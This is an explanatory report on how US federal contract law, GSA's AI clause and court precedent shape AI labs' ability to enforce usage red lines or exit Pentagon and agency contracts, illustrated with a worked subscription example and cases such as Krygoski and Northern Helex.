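# AI labs' exit rights and red lines in US government contracts

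## Red lines, exit and how the US government buys AI

Several American AI companies sell their models to the US government, including the military. Some of them prohibit certain uses, and call these limits red lines. Two common ones are bans on mass surveillance of people inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon has begun to insist on contracts without such limits. A company's ability to hold a red line against such a large customer depends partly on whether it can leave.

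Within days of each other in early 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made public statements about how their work for the Pentagon might end. OpenAI agreed on February 27 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it wrote of the contract that it "could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms", though it did not expect that to happen. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic had by then refused the Pentagon's terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive promised that if the department dropped the company, Anthropic would help to arrange "a smooth transition to another provider" and keep its models available, on the terms it had proposed,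 for as long as the department needed them. Anthropic repeated the offer of a smooth transition in its reply to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

OpenAI claimed the power to end a contract already in progress over a breach by the other side. Anthropic's statement contained no such claim. Amodei rejected new terms and offered to keep working until the customer found a replacement, which is closer to an orderly handover than to a threat.

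### Why a red line rests on exit

A lab that hosts its own model may not need to leave a contract to enforce its red lines. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, use classifiers to screen requests and answers, and monitor use. OpenAI calls its set of such controls a safety stack. Its Pentagon deployment runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If that is right, the company can block a forbidden use without ending the contract.

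Other deployments give the lab much less visibility into how its model is used. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026), points out that Claude runs on classified networks inside another company's product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Data rules can limit a lab's visibility further. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have let vendor staff look at government data only where strictly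 necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, and they would have had to log and justify each look. The draft also forbade the AI system to refuse requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA later revised the draft, but the original version would have made it hard for a vendor to detect or stop a forbidden use.

The only sanction left to a lab in that position is to stop supplying the government. But a lab that cannot observe a forbidden use also cannot tell when to leave, unless a journalist, an insider or a court reveals the use. Tillipman's point about timing applies even to a lab with good information, because by the time a vendor exercises a right to terminate, the government has already done what the vendor objected to. The threat to leave therefore has to work in advance, by making officials unwilling to risk losing the model, and it can do that only if they believe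 the lab would leave.

### Five ways to walk away

Talk of "walking away" blurs together five acts, which differ in the legal power they need and in what they leave the customer holding.

- A lab can refuse to sign a contract, or an amendment to a contract it already has. This takes no special legal power, because the lab owes nothing under terms it never accepted. Anthropic did this when it turned down a follow-up deal for classified networks. Earlier agreements stay in force, however, and the lab must still perform them.
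- It can decline to renew. The lab performs until the contract runs out and then stops. This is lawful but slow: the Pentagon's prototype agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from July 2025 and run for two years.
- It can terminate for breach, which is what OpenAI described. The government must first have broken the contract, normally through a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to free the other party from its own obligations. The lab has to know of the breach and be able to prove it. It may also have to give notice and allow time for a cure.
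- It can suspend service during a dispute. The contract survives, but the lab withholds the model until someone settles the disagreement. Under ordinary federal contracts this collides with the duty to proceed, the contractor's obligation to keep performing while a dispute is pending.
- It can technically switch the model off, by revoking access or shutting down the servers. This depends on who controls the machines, and a lab may have the ability without the right. A lab whose model runs on someone else's hardware may have the right without the ability.

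An exit right, in the strict sense, is a legal power to stop supplying before the contract ends. A lab needs one to terminate or suspend a contract, but not to refuse to sign or decline to renew. A lab that cuts off access without one has probably broken the contract, whatever its reasons.

Blocking a single use differs from all five. If the contract allows it, a lab can enforce a red line without exiting by running a classifier that stops one kind of request while the service continues.

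The government can also affect whether an exit succeeds. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. She concludes that termination may not be available in national security work. The report concerned an ongoing war, and an office that uses a chatbot for paperwork would have far less reason to use such powers.

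### The buying routes

A lab's exit options depend first on how the government bought its model. Tillipman described the main purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, written during the dispute of early 2026. She argued that a vendor's power to limit government use depends on the route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

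Agencies most commonly buy AI through commercial purchases under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Part 12 lets agencies buy what the market already sells, on roughly the market's terms. The starting point is the vendor's standard conditions on use, suspension and termination, including its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do. Mandatory federal clauses can override these conditions. An agency that wants broader rights must ask for them and often pay extra. Many agencies don't buy AI separately but add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an existing software licence and inherit its terms. The Defense Department has used a rewritten Part 12 since February 1, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*.

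Agencies can instead order from the GSA schedule, a catalogue of contracts GSA has negotiated in advance for the whole government. The ordering agency largely accepts the master terms. When Tillipman wrote in March, this tended to protect vendors, because if GSA had accepted a use policy in the master agreement, a single agency generally could not override it.

GSA has since changed the master terms. Its March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, which is hard to reconcile with any right to withdraw the system early. After industry objected, GSA dropped that licence in June and limited use to the scope of the particular contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19, and GSA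 planned to add it to the schedule in November. It takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts too.

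Other transaction agreements (OTs) are not subject to the FAR. The Pentagon uses them for research, prototypes and some production, and in July 2025 it signed prototype OTs worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The FAR's standard clauses do not apply to OTs, and neither does the Contract Disputes Act, which governs most disputes between agencies and contractors. The parties may copy those rules into an OT but do not have to. An OT could therefore give a lab a generous right to suspend service or no right at all, and outsiders cannot tell which without reading it. The FAR has its own process for negotiating tailored terms, the negotiated procurement under Part 15, but agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow.

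The last route is through an integrator, a prime contractor such as Palantir that builds a lab's model into its own product. The lab may have no contract with the government for that use. Its rights come from a commercial agreement with the integrator, whose duties to the government come from a separate contract with the agency. If the lab withdraws, the integrator still owes the government a working product. GSA's March draft shows how an agency can exploit this arrangement. It would have made the prime contractor responsible for the compliance of an AI supplier that had signed nothing with the government.

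A lab can supply the government through several routes at once. Anthropic held a prototype OT directly with the Pentagon while Claude ran on classified networks through Palantir. To leave completely, Anthropic would have had to exit both arrangements, which had different counterparties and terms.

### The January 2026 memo and "any lawful use"

Until 2026 the Pentagon could accept a vendor's limits in one deal and reject them in another. Hegseth set out to end that with the Department of War's 2026 AI strategy, a memo issued on January 9. He ordered the department's head of acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. Under that standard the government may use a model for anything the law allows, and the vendor may not add further limits. The public announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure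 American Military AI Dominance*, did not mention the requirement.

A second sentence in the memo may matter more. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy would not meet the requirement. The blogger thezvi argued in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that this worry explains why both sides fought so hard over the wording, since a vendor that has promised all lawful use might break its contract by building in refusals of lawful requests.

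Some evidence suggests that officials wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document disclosed through a lawsuit described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording, and the Pentagon denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with the company. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is decent evidence that the Pentagon asked for this wording, but poor evidence that OpenAI accepted it.

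Other orders in the memo affect exit less directly. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which makes the department depend on a steady supply from the labs. He also told program managers to insist on modular systems whose components outsiders can replace without the prime contractor's help. If they succeed, a departing lab will be easier to replace and its threat to leave will carry less weight. The Pentagon's most recent contract templates, from October, instead address the administration's demand for "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

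"Lawful" is also a less fixed limit than it sounds. Amodei gave the example of data the government can already buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements and web browsing. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone, and he argued that where such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law has not kept up. Tillipman stresses that the government is usually the only party deciding, in the moment, whether a use is lawful, and a vendor who disagrees must pursue its complaint afterwards.

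### Who should set the limits

The first argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, while a vendor's executives answer to the company's owners. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts the argument of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that one private company cannot set the rules of the US military. Companies also change their rules. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable restriction a year later. Another worry is that a vendor might disable a system in the middle of an operation.

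Some of the labs' own leaders concede much of this. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that they do not get to make operational decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, also told The Intercept that she found it worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are properly the obligations of states.

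The case for the supplier is that it is setting a condition of sale, not giving the government an order. Tillipman observes that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and Part 12 makes the vendor's terms the normal starting point. A supplier may also know its product's failings better than the buyer does. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons largely for this reason, saying that today's models are not reliable enough and that he would not knowingly sell something that endangered soldiers and civilians. He added that the department was free to choose contractors whose views were closer to its own.

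That last concession is sound only if other contractors can do the job. One lab's refusal leaves the government's policy intact when several labs offer comparable models, but it starts to work like a veto when a single model is embedded in military systems. Anthropic was the first frontier lab on classified networks, and Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. A lab's threat has force when replacements are scarce, which is also when the Pentagon's complaint about private power is hardest to dismiss.

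Neither argument settles what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's August 27, 2026 ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits left the Pentagon free to reject Claude over its restrictions but barred it from turning the disagreement into a wider campaign against the company. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel measure against Anthropic a month later, so a lab considering a refusal cannot yet count on the protection in Lin's ruling.

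## What standard federal contract terms let each side do

The standard clauses in an ordinary federal contract heavily favour the government on ending the contract early. The government can end it whenever it likes and pay only for what it has received, plus some closing costs. The lab has no equivalent right, and if it believes the government has broken the terms, it usually has to file a claim and keep supplying the model while officials, and perhaps judges, consider it.

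The wording of these clauses is changing. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began rewriting it in plainer language and issued the new text as model class deviations, which are substitute wording that agencies can use before formal rulemaking. Virtually all agencies have adopted them, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking started in June 2026, when the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three sets of proposed rules. That set covers disputes, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and contract terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. A second set includes commercial buying, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Until the council finishes, most new contracts use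 the deviation text, and older contracts keep their older wording unless the parties amend them.

The main powers compare as follows.

| | Government | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract when the other side has done nothing wrong | Yes, at any time | No general right |
| End it because the other side has failed | Yes, and it can charge the contractor for a replacement | Only for a material breach, at the risk that a court disagrees |
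| Pause | Yes, if the contract has a stop-work or suspension clause | Usually not while a dispute is pending |
| Change the terms alone | Within limits, but not in commercial contracts | No |
| Extend the contract alone | Yes, if it holds an option | No |

### Termination for convenience

FAR 52.249-2 is the termination clause for most fixed-price purchases outside the commercial rules. It lets the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, end all or part of the work if they decide that doing so is in the government's interest. The contractor must then stop work, cancel its subcontracts and submit a settlement proposal within a year. It recovers its costs, the expense of closing down and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but no profit on the work that was canceled.

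Commercial contracts, which the government usually uses to buy AI, have a shorter termination-for-convenience clause, FAR 52.212-4(l). It lets the government end the contract for its "sole convenience", without giving a reason. The vendor receives a share of the price that matches the share of the work it has done, plus any reasonable charges that it can show from its ordinary records resulted from the termination. Courts will question the decision if the contractor proves bad faith or an abuse of discretion, but few contractors succeed.

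The government's power to end a contract for its own convenience began in wartime. Army regulations of 1863 required contracts for soldiers' provisions to allow termination whenever the Commissary General ordered it. In 1876 the Supreme Court, in *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Co.*, upheld a settlement the Navy had made after halting work on machinery it no longer wanted. Mass cancellations followed both world wars, and in 1944 Congress passed the Contract Settlement Act to speed up payments to contractors. The military kept the clause in peacetime, and civilian agencies made it standard in the 1960s.

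A contractor cannot reliably escape the clause by leaving it out. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, under a contract with no termination clause, and the builder sued for its expected profits. The Court of Claims refused to award them, holding that the clause applied as if the parties had written it in because procurement regulations required it.

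Termination for convenience was originally meant to stop the government from paying for cannons and rations after a war had ended. It also applies to language model subscriptions, which involve no such stockpile, so an agency that no longer accepts a vendor's red lines can leave at modest cost. The announced value of a multi-year award is a maximum, and the vendor can count only on what it has already earned.

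### Default, changes and options

Termination for default is the harsher power. Under the fixed-price clause, FAR 52.249-8, the government may use it when a contractor delivers late, falls so far behind that it endangers the contract, or breaks another term. In the last two cases, the contracting officer must first send a cure notice and allow at least ten days to fix the problem. After terminating, the government may buy similar services elsewhere and charge the contractor for any extra cost. The contractor does not owe that cost if the failure had causes beyond its control, such as a flood or an embargo, but its own decision to withdraw would not count as such a cause.

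In commercial contracts, termination for default is called termination for cause. SamSearch's plain-language guide *FAR 12.403—Termination* contrasts it with termination for convenience. The government has the same remedies as any commercial buyer, and the preferred one is replacement at the vendor's expense. If a court or board later finds that the government had no ground for default, the termination becomes one for convenience. The most the government owes is therefore what it would have owed for terminating for convenience, while the vendor's potential loss has no comparable limit.

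A threat to leave can itself lead to termination. Under the commercial clause, the government may demand adequate assurances of future performance and may terminate for cause if the vendor fails to give them. A lab that says publicly it might withdraw its model mid-contract gives the contracting officer good reason to demand those assurances. The lab must then either give up the threat by promising to keep supplying the model, or risk termination for cause while it is still providing the service.

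Commercial terms protect vendors from unilateral changes better than noncommercial terms do. In noncommercial fixed-price contracts, the Changes clause (FAR 52.243-1) lets the contracting officer change the work unilaterally, within the general scope of the contract. The contractor may ask for more money but must carry on with the contract as changed. In a commercial contract, both sides must agree to a change in writing, so an agency that has accepted a lab's usage policy in such a contract cannot remove it by order. The agency can propose an amendment and, if the lab declines, end the contract for convenience.

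A lab may be unable to leave by declining to renew if its contract includes options. Under FAR 52.217-9, the government can extend a contract for further periods, at prices fixed at the start, by giving notice in time. Under FAR 52.217-8, it can require up to six more months of services. A lab that signs for one year with four option years must therefore serve for five if the government exercises them all. The lab is free to stop after the first year only if the contract has no options or requires the lab to approve them too.

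### The duty to proceed

A contractor with a grievance must use the Disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1. The Department of Energy's *Part 33*, that agency's copy of the overhauled rules, contains the November 2025 wording, under which a claim can seek money or the "adjustment or interpretation of contract terms". A lab could therefore file a claim asking for a ruling that its contract forbids a certain use.

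The contracting officer, who represents the government, rules on a claim first. The contractor must certify any claim above $100,000 as honest and accurate, and the officer has 60 days to decide it or name a later date for deciding. If the officer misses the deadline, the claim counts as refused. The contractor has 90 days from a written decision to appeal to an agency board, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Until any claim "arising under the contract" is finally resolved, the contractor "must proceed diligently with performance".

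That last phrase leaves a gap. A claim arises under a contract if some clause other than the Disputes clause provides the relief the contractor wants. Otherwise, it merely relates to the contract. If an agency orders a vendor to support twice as many users as the contract covers, the Changes clause provides for a price adjustment, so the claim arises under the contract and the vendor has to keep working. But if an agency runs a lab's model on surveillance data in breach of an agreed usage policy, no clause provides relief. The lab's claim for breach only relates to the contract, and the basic clause does not expressly oblige the lab to continue.

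This gap is the most useful one in the standard terms for a lab with red lines, but it does not by itself give the lab a right to stop work. The lab would still need a material breach by the government, and it would bear the risk of having misjudged one. The overhaul may also have narrowed the gap. The older text put the duty to perform and the duty to obey the contracting officer in one sentence and tied both to claims arising under the contract. The new basic clause puts the duty to obey in its own sentence: "The Contractor must comply with any decision of the Contracting Officer." A government lawyer could argue that this sentence also covers decisions on breach claims, so that an officer who rejects a lab's claim could order it back to work.

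Agencies can close the gap with a variant called Alternate I, which extends the duty to proceed to claims "arising under or relating to the contract", including claims for breach. Congress made this possible in the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. Before that law, the duty covered only claims arising under a contract. A contracting officer must use Alternate I whenever the agency determines, under its own procedures, that work has to continue during any dispute. When a dispute relating to the contract begins, the officer must consider financing the continued work but does not have to provide the money.

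Defense buyers have used Alternate I most readily. The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR has long prescribed it for aircraft, spacecraft and launch vehicles, naval vessels, missile systems, tracked combat vehicles and related electronic systems, and wherever the contracting officer finds continued performance vital to national security or to public health and welfare. The head of a contracting office can require it in other cases. The supplement is under revision along with the FAR, so the list may change. Language models are not on the list, but an officer buying one for a classified network could easily make the national security finding. Before signing, a lab can check whether the contract includes Alternate I, which determines whether the lab has any room to stop work over a breach claim.

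### GSA's rule on software licences

Software vendors usually attach standard terms to their products, which often let the vendor suspend a customer who violates them. GSA calls such terms commercial supplier agreements and overrides parts of them. The rule that does this was long in paragraph (w) of GSAR 552.212-4, in GSA's supplement to the FAR. The July 2026 text moves it to paragraph (v). GSA's senior procurement executive issued that text under a memo, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*.

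The rule bars a vendor from withdrawing, ending or pausing the government's licence rights on its own authority unless the contract allows it. If the vendor believes the agency has broken the agreement, it must keep performing while it pursues its rights under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute. GSA's contracting staff had to use the new text starting October 19, 2026. A parallel clause applies the same ban to noncommercial purchases.

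This rule goes further than the basic Disputes clause because it directly addresses vendors who allege breach. A lab could still argue that it need not keep performing while a breach claim is pending. The rule requires continued performance "as set forth in" the disputes paragraph of the commercial terms, which has traditionally covered only disputes arising under the contract. This argument is weak, however, because the sentence requiring continued performance would then have almost no effect in the one situation it describes.

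The exception for what "this contract" allows is the better route, but a suspension right in the vendor's own usage policy probably does not qualify. When parts of a contract conflict, GSA gives priority to the schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the government is buying. The rule on supplier agreements ranks second and the vendor's own terms third. A lab that wants to keep a right to suspend therefore needs the government to agree to it in a higher-ranking part of the contract, such as the schedule.

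Other paragraphs of the same rule narrow a lab's choices further:

- A vendor may revise its terms after the award only if the change is not material. Material changes include any that alter the government's rights or lower the level of service. A lab cannot add a red line mid-contract without a signed amendment.
- Courts may issue an injunction against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one. A lab that proves a forbidden use can seek money, but it should not expect an order that stops the use.
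- A vendor may audit the government's compliance at its own expense. The remedy the rule describes for any discrepancy is an additional charge, which makes sense for a customer with too many users and very little sense for a customer who has crossed a red line.
- Subscriptions do not renew automatically, so unless the government holds an option, the vendor can let the arrangement lapse.

The rule applies to purchases that GSA makes and orders that other agencies place through its schedule. When a defense office buys a subscription directly under the FAR, the rule does not apply, and more of the vendor's suspension terms carry over, except where federal law or the Disputes clause overrides them.

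### The contractor's narrow exits

A few standard terms release a contractor before the contract ends, most clearly when funding runs out. Some contracts are funded in instalments, and GSA's clause for fixed-price services funded this way, 552.232-70, obliges the contractor to perform only up to the amount the government has set aside. The contractor must warn the contracting officer before the bill reaches about 85 percent of that amount. If no more money arrives by the agreed date, the officer must terminate the unfunded work for convenience. Cost-reimbursement contracts contain a similar limit. A lab cannot rely on this exit, because it opens only if the government fails to provide more money. Most fixed-price contracts are also fully funded from the start.

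GSA's schedule contracts have traditionally let either side cancel the master contract on 30 days' written notice, even if the other side has not breached it. This is the closest thing to a true exit right in the standard terms. Cancelling stops new orders, but each order an agency has already placed is a separate contract that the vendor generally has to finish. A lab could use the clause to stop taking on new government customers within a month while still serving existing ones for the rest of their terms.

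The parties can also agree to end the contract. Contracting officers may accept a settlement in which neither side pays, usually when the government can get what it needs elsewhere and owes nothing for past work. Anthropic's offer of a smooth transition fits this pattern, and it depends on the government's consent.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA has also written a clause specifically for AI. It released the first draft in March 2026, soon after what the law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft included a licence for any lawful purpose and a ban on refusals based on vendor policy, but two details softened these terms. First, it did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A refusal that came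 from training would apparently have been allowed, while one that came from a classifier or a written usage policy would not. Second, an agency and its vendor could agree to revise the licence and refusal terms when they placed an order. A lab with enough bargaining power could have restored its red lines one order at a time, while a lab without it would have had to accept the default terms.

The draft's rule making prime contractors responsible for their AI suppliers would have burdened smaller companies most. Baker Botts, another law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance, even though its only agreement with that supplier is a click-through one it cannot negotiate.

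The June revision, which narrowed the licence, also limited it to the model's commercially available features and functions, according to Crowell & Moring. A lab could therefore argue that if its ordinary product refuses certain requests from every customer, those refusals are part of what the government agreed to buy.

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, with some of the changes that industry had asked for (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). According to Will, it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with public comment. It applies when the government buys AI, but not to tools that contractors use only internally. Prime contractors must now use their "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, a higher standard than the due diligence in the June draft. Among subcontractors, the clause applies only to those that handle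 government data. A lab that hosts its model behind an integrator's product would normally handle such data, so the clause would apply to it even if it didn't deal with the government directly.

The final clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias in its answers or makes it perform worse. A lab may therefore have to report tighter filters if they make the model worse at the government's work.

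### The "unbiased AI" rule and who pays for removal

Terms on who pays to remove a model originate in a separate policy, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It also required their contracts to make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued follow-up guidance that, according to Crowell & Moring, imposed transparency and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their procurement policies.

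Under GSA's March draft, a vendor that broke the "Unbiased AI Principles" would have owed reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap and no chance to correct the fault first. The June draft added a cap, written notice, time to correct the fault and a requirement that the government explain its finding. Will reports that the final clause drops most of the wording about unbiased principles. A contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". GSA capped the vendor's liability for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the order.

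These terms matter to red lines because officials might treat a model's refusal as a violation. The March draft forbade vendors to encode "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers. An agency whose model refused to help with surveillance might have called the refusal ideological and billed the vendor for removing the system. The final wording concerns prompts that seek factual information or analysis, which makes that argument harder to defend. By contrast, if the government ends a contract for convenience, it normally pays to remove the system from its own networks.

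### A $12 million subscription

Suppose a lab sells an agency a 12-month subscription for a fixed price of $12 million, earned at $1 million a month. The contract follows the commercial terms and has no options. After four months, the lab and the agency disagree about how the agency uses the model.

If the agency ends the contract for convenience after four months, when the lab has done a third of the work, the lab receives about $4 million. It can also recover charges that the termination caused, such as a fee for cancelling server capacity reserved for this customer. If it documents $300,000 of these charges, it receives about $4.3 million in total. It gets nothing for the remaining eight months, however profitable they would have been. If the agency paid for the year in advance, the lab returns the part it has not earned.

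If the lab switches off the model instead, the contracting officer will probably send a cure notice or demand assurances that service will resume. When the lab declines, the officer terminates for cause. The lab keeps the $4 million for the months the agency accepted. The agency then looks for a replacement for the last eight months, which would have cost $8 million under the old contract. If a rival charges $1.3 million a month, or $10.4 million in total, the lab owes the $2.4 million difference, and the agency may claim other losses, such as the cost of reconnecting its systems. If GSA's AI clause applies and its decommissioning term covers this kind of termination, the lab could owe up to another $3 million, a quarter of the order.

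| What happens after month four | What the lab ends up with |
|---|---|
| The agency terminates for convenience | $4.3 million |
| The lab stops, and the agency pays more for a replacement | $1.6 million |
| The same, with decommissioning costs at the cap | A loss of $1.4 million |
| The lab keeps supplying and files a claim | $12 million, while the disputed use may continue |

The replacement figure could easily be smaller. The agency has to buy a comparable service at a reasonable price, and the lab pays only if that price is higher. Where several labs offer similar models and prices are falling, the extra cost may be zero. It would be largest where few vendors can do the work, such as on a classified network that only one or two labs have clearance to serve. The government would also most want the lab to stay in those cases.

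The last row of the table shows why the government rarely needs to threaten a lab. If the lab files its claim at the end of month four, the contracting officer may take until the end of month six or later to decide, and an appeal can easily run past month twelve. By the time a judge decides whether the agency broke the usage policy, the subscription has ended and the agency has had full use of the model.

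If the lab stops work and later proves that the breach was material and so entitled it to stop, the termination for cause cannot stand. It is usually converted to a termination for convenience, so even a complete win returns the lab to about $4.3 million and does not restore the $8 million.

The damage to a company's record may be a larger penalty than the money. Contracting officers report a termination for cause to a government-wide database that other agencies consult when judging whether a bidder is responsible enough for a new contract. The agency also writes a performance evaluation that later buyers can read. A wilful failure to perform is a ground for debarment, which bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch. Koses's text directs GSA staff to refer serious performance deficiencies to the official who decides such cases, and notes that deficiencies across more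 than one contract may warrant debarment. The company then has 30 days to respond. A lab that walked away from several agencies at once over the same red line would have deficiencies on more than one contract, although it could argue that a principled, openly announced refusal is weak evidence about its reliability on other work.

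## What courts have said about contractors who stop work

Federal courts have repeatedly said that a contractor may lawfully stop work once the government has materially breached the contract. But judges decide whether a breach was material long after the contractor has stopped, and a contractor that was wrong about this has itself breached the contract.

Most of the rules come from the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in federal contract disputes, and from the older Court of Claims, whose precedents it follows. The leading cases concern helium, timber, house paint and surplus bombs, so an AI lab relying on them has to argue by analogy.

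### Limits on termination for convenience

The Christian doctrine takes its name from the 1963 Fort Polk ruling, which denied a builder its expected profits. Under the doctrine, courts read a missing clause into a contract if regulations require the clause and it expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. The termination for convenience clause meets both conditions. The FAR requires no clauses in an OT, so a court would have none to read in.

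For a while, the courts seemed ready to restrict the government's power to terminate contracts for convenience. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), a company had agreed to do maintenance at Navy housing near San Diego, including pest control at $500 a call. The Navy gave the pest control to its own public works department, which charged less. When the company sued, the government argued that it owed nothing for the lost work because it could have terminated for convenience. The Court of Claims disagreed and held that the company could recover breach damages. According to the lead opinion, the government may use the termination clause only if circumstances have changed since it signed the contract, and the Navy already knew about the lower price when it signed.

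The Federal Circuit abandoned that test in *Krygoski Construction Co. v. United States* (1996). The Army had hired Krygoski to demolish buildings at an abandoned airfield and missile site. After the company found far more asbestos than the Army had estimated, the Army ended the contract and sought new bids. The trial court followed *Torncello* and awarded breach damages. The Federal Circuit reversed, so Krygoski could recover only termination costs. It confined *Torncello* to cases where the government signs a contract it never means to honour.

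An agency that accepts a lab's red lines and terminates its contract after a change of policy has not done that. *Krygoski* does leave room for a limited challenge, since the court wrote that an officer may not terminate simply to get a better bargain elsewhere. A lab that lost its contract to a rival with no red lines could argue that the agency did this, but the agency would reply that its needs had changed.

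A contractor can still argue bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, and a contractor needs clear and convincing evidence to prove otherwise. The law firm Peckar & Abramson's Govconlaw Blog gives two examples of bad faith, a specific intent to injure the contractor and a conspiracy to get rid of it. The blog describes success as rare but cites one contractor's win in *Bowles v. United States* (2019). An official's dislike of a company's politics would probably not be enough if the agency also had an ordinary reason to buy a different model.

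A contractor that proves the government ended its contract in bad faith can recover much more money. The U.S. Court of Claims explained in *Allied Materials Equipment Co* (1977) that the termination clause exists to spare the government the damages ordinary contract law would impose, and that the government must act in good faith to use it. If the lab whose $12 million subscription ended after four months proved bad faith, it could claim its lost profit on the other eight months.

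### When the government breaks the contract first

In 1961 the Interior Department agreed to buy helium from four companies for 22 years. The contracts gave the government no general right to terminate for convenience. By 1970 the program was losing money, and Interior had stopped paying one supplier, Northern Helex, while pressing all four to accept a lower price. Northern Helex kept delivering, but wrote in June 1970 that the nonpayment was a material breach and that it was not waiving its rights. In December it sued and treated the contract as over. Interior paid the overdue $8.7 million three weeks later.

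The payment came too late, and in January 1972 the Court of Claims ruled that the nonpayment justified Northern Helex in ending the contract and that the company had not waived the breach by continuing to deliver. The company then sought $99,964,000, according to the court's later damages opinion, *Northern Helex Company v. United States*. The judges allowed only lost profits. They started from the $80.3 million that the government would have paid over the remaining years and subtracted about $43.1 million in costs the company would have incurred, before further deductions. The lost profits were still far more than the company would have received in a termination for convenience. A lab under a standard FAR contract could not expect such a result.

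Two other helium suppliers kept performing and lost much of their leverage. When Interior announced in 1971 that it was ending their contracts, they won a court order keeping the contracts in force. They delivered helium until November 1973, although the government paid for none of it after June 1972. They later argued that the government's earlier conduct had already ended the contracts, but the U.S. Court of Claims rejected that argument in *Cities Service Helex, Inc. v. United States* (1976). The court said a material breach only gives the injured party a choice between ending the contract and continuing it, and a party that continues can claim only partial damages. The two companies had chosen to continue, because they had gone to court to make the government perform. They could still sue over the unpaid bills and the government's final shutdown of the pipeline.

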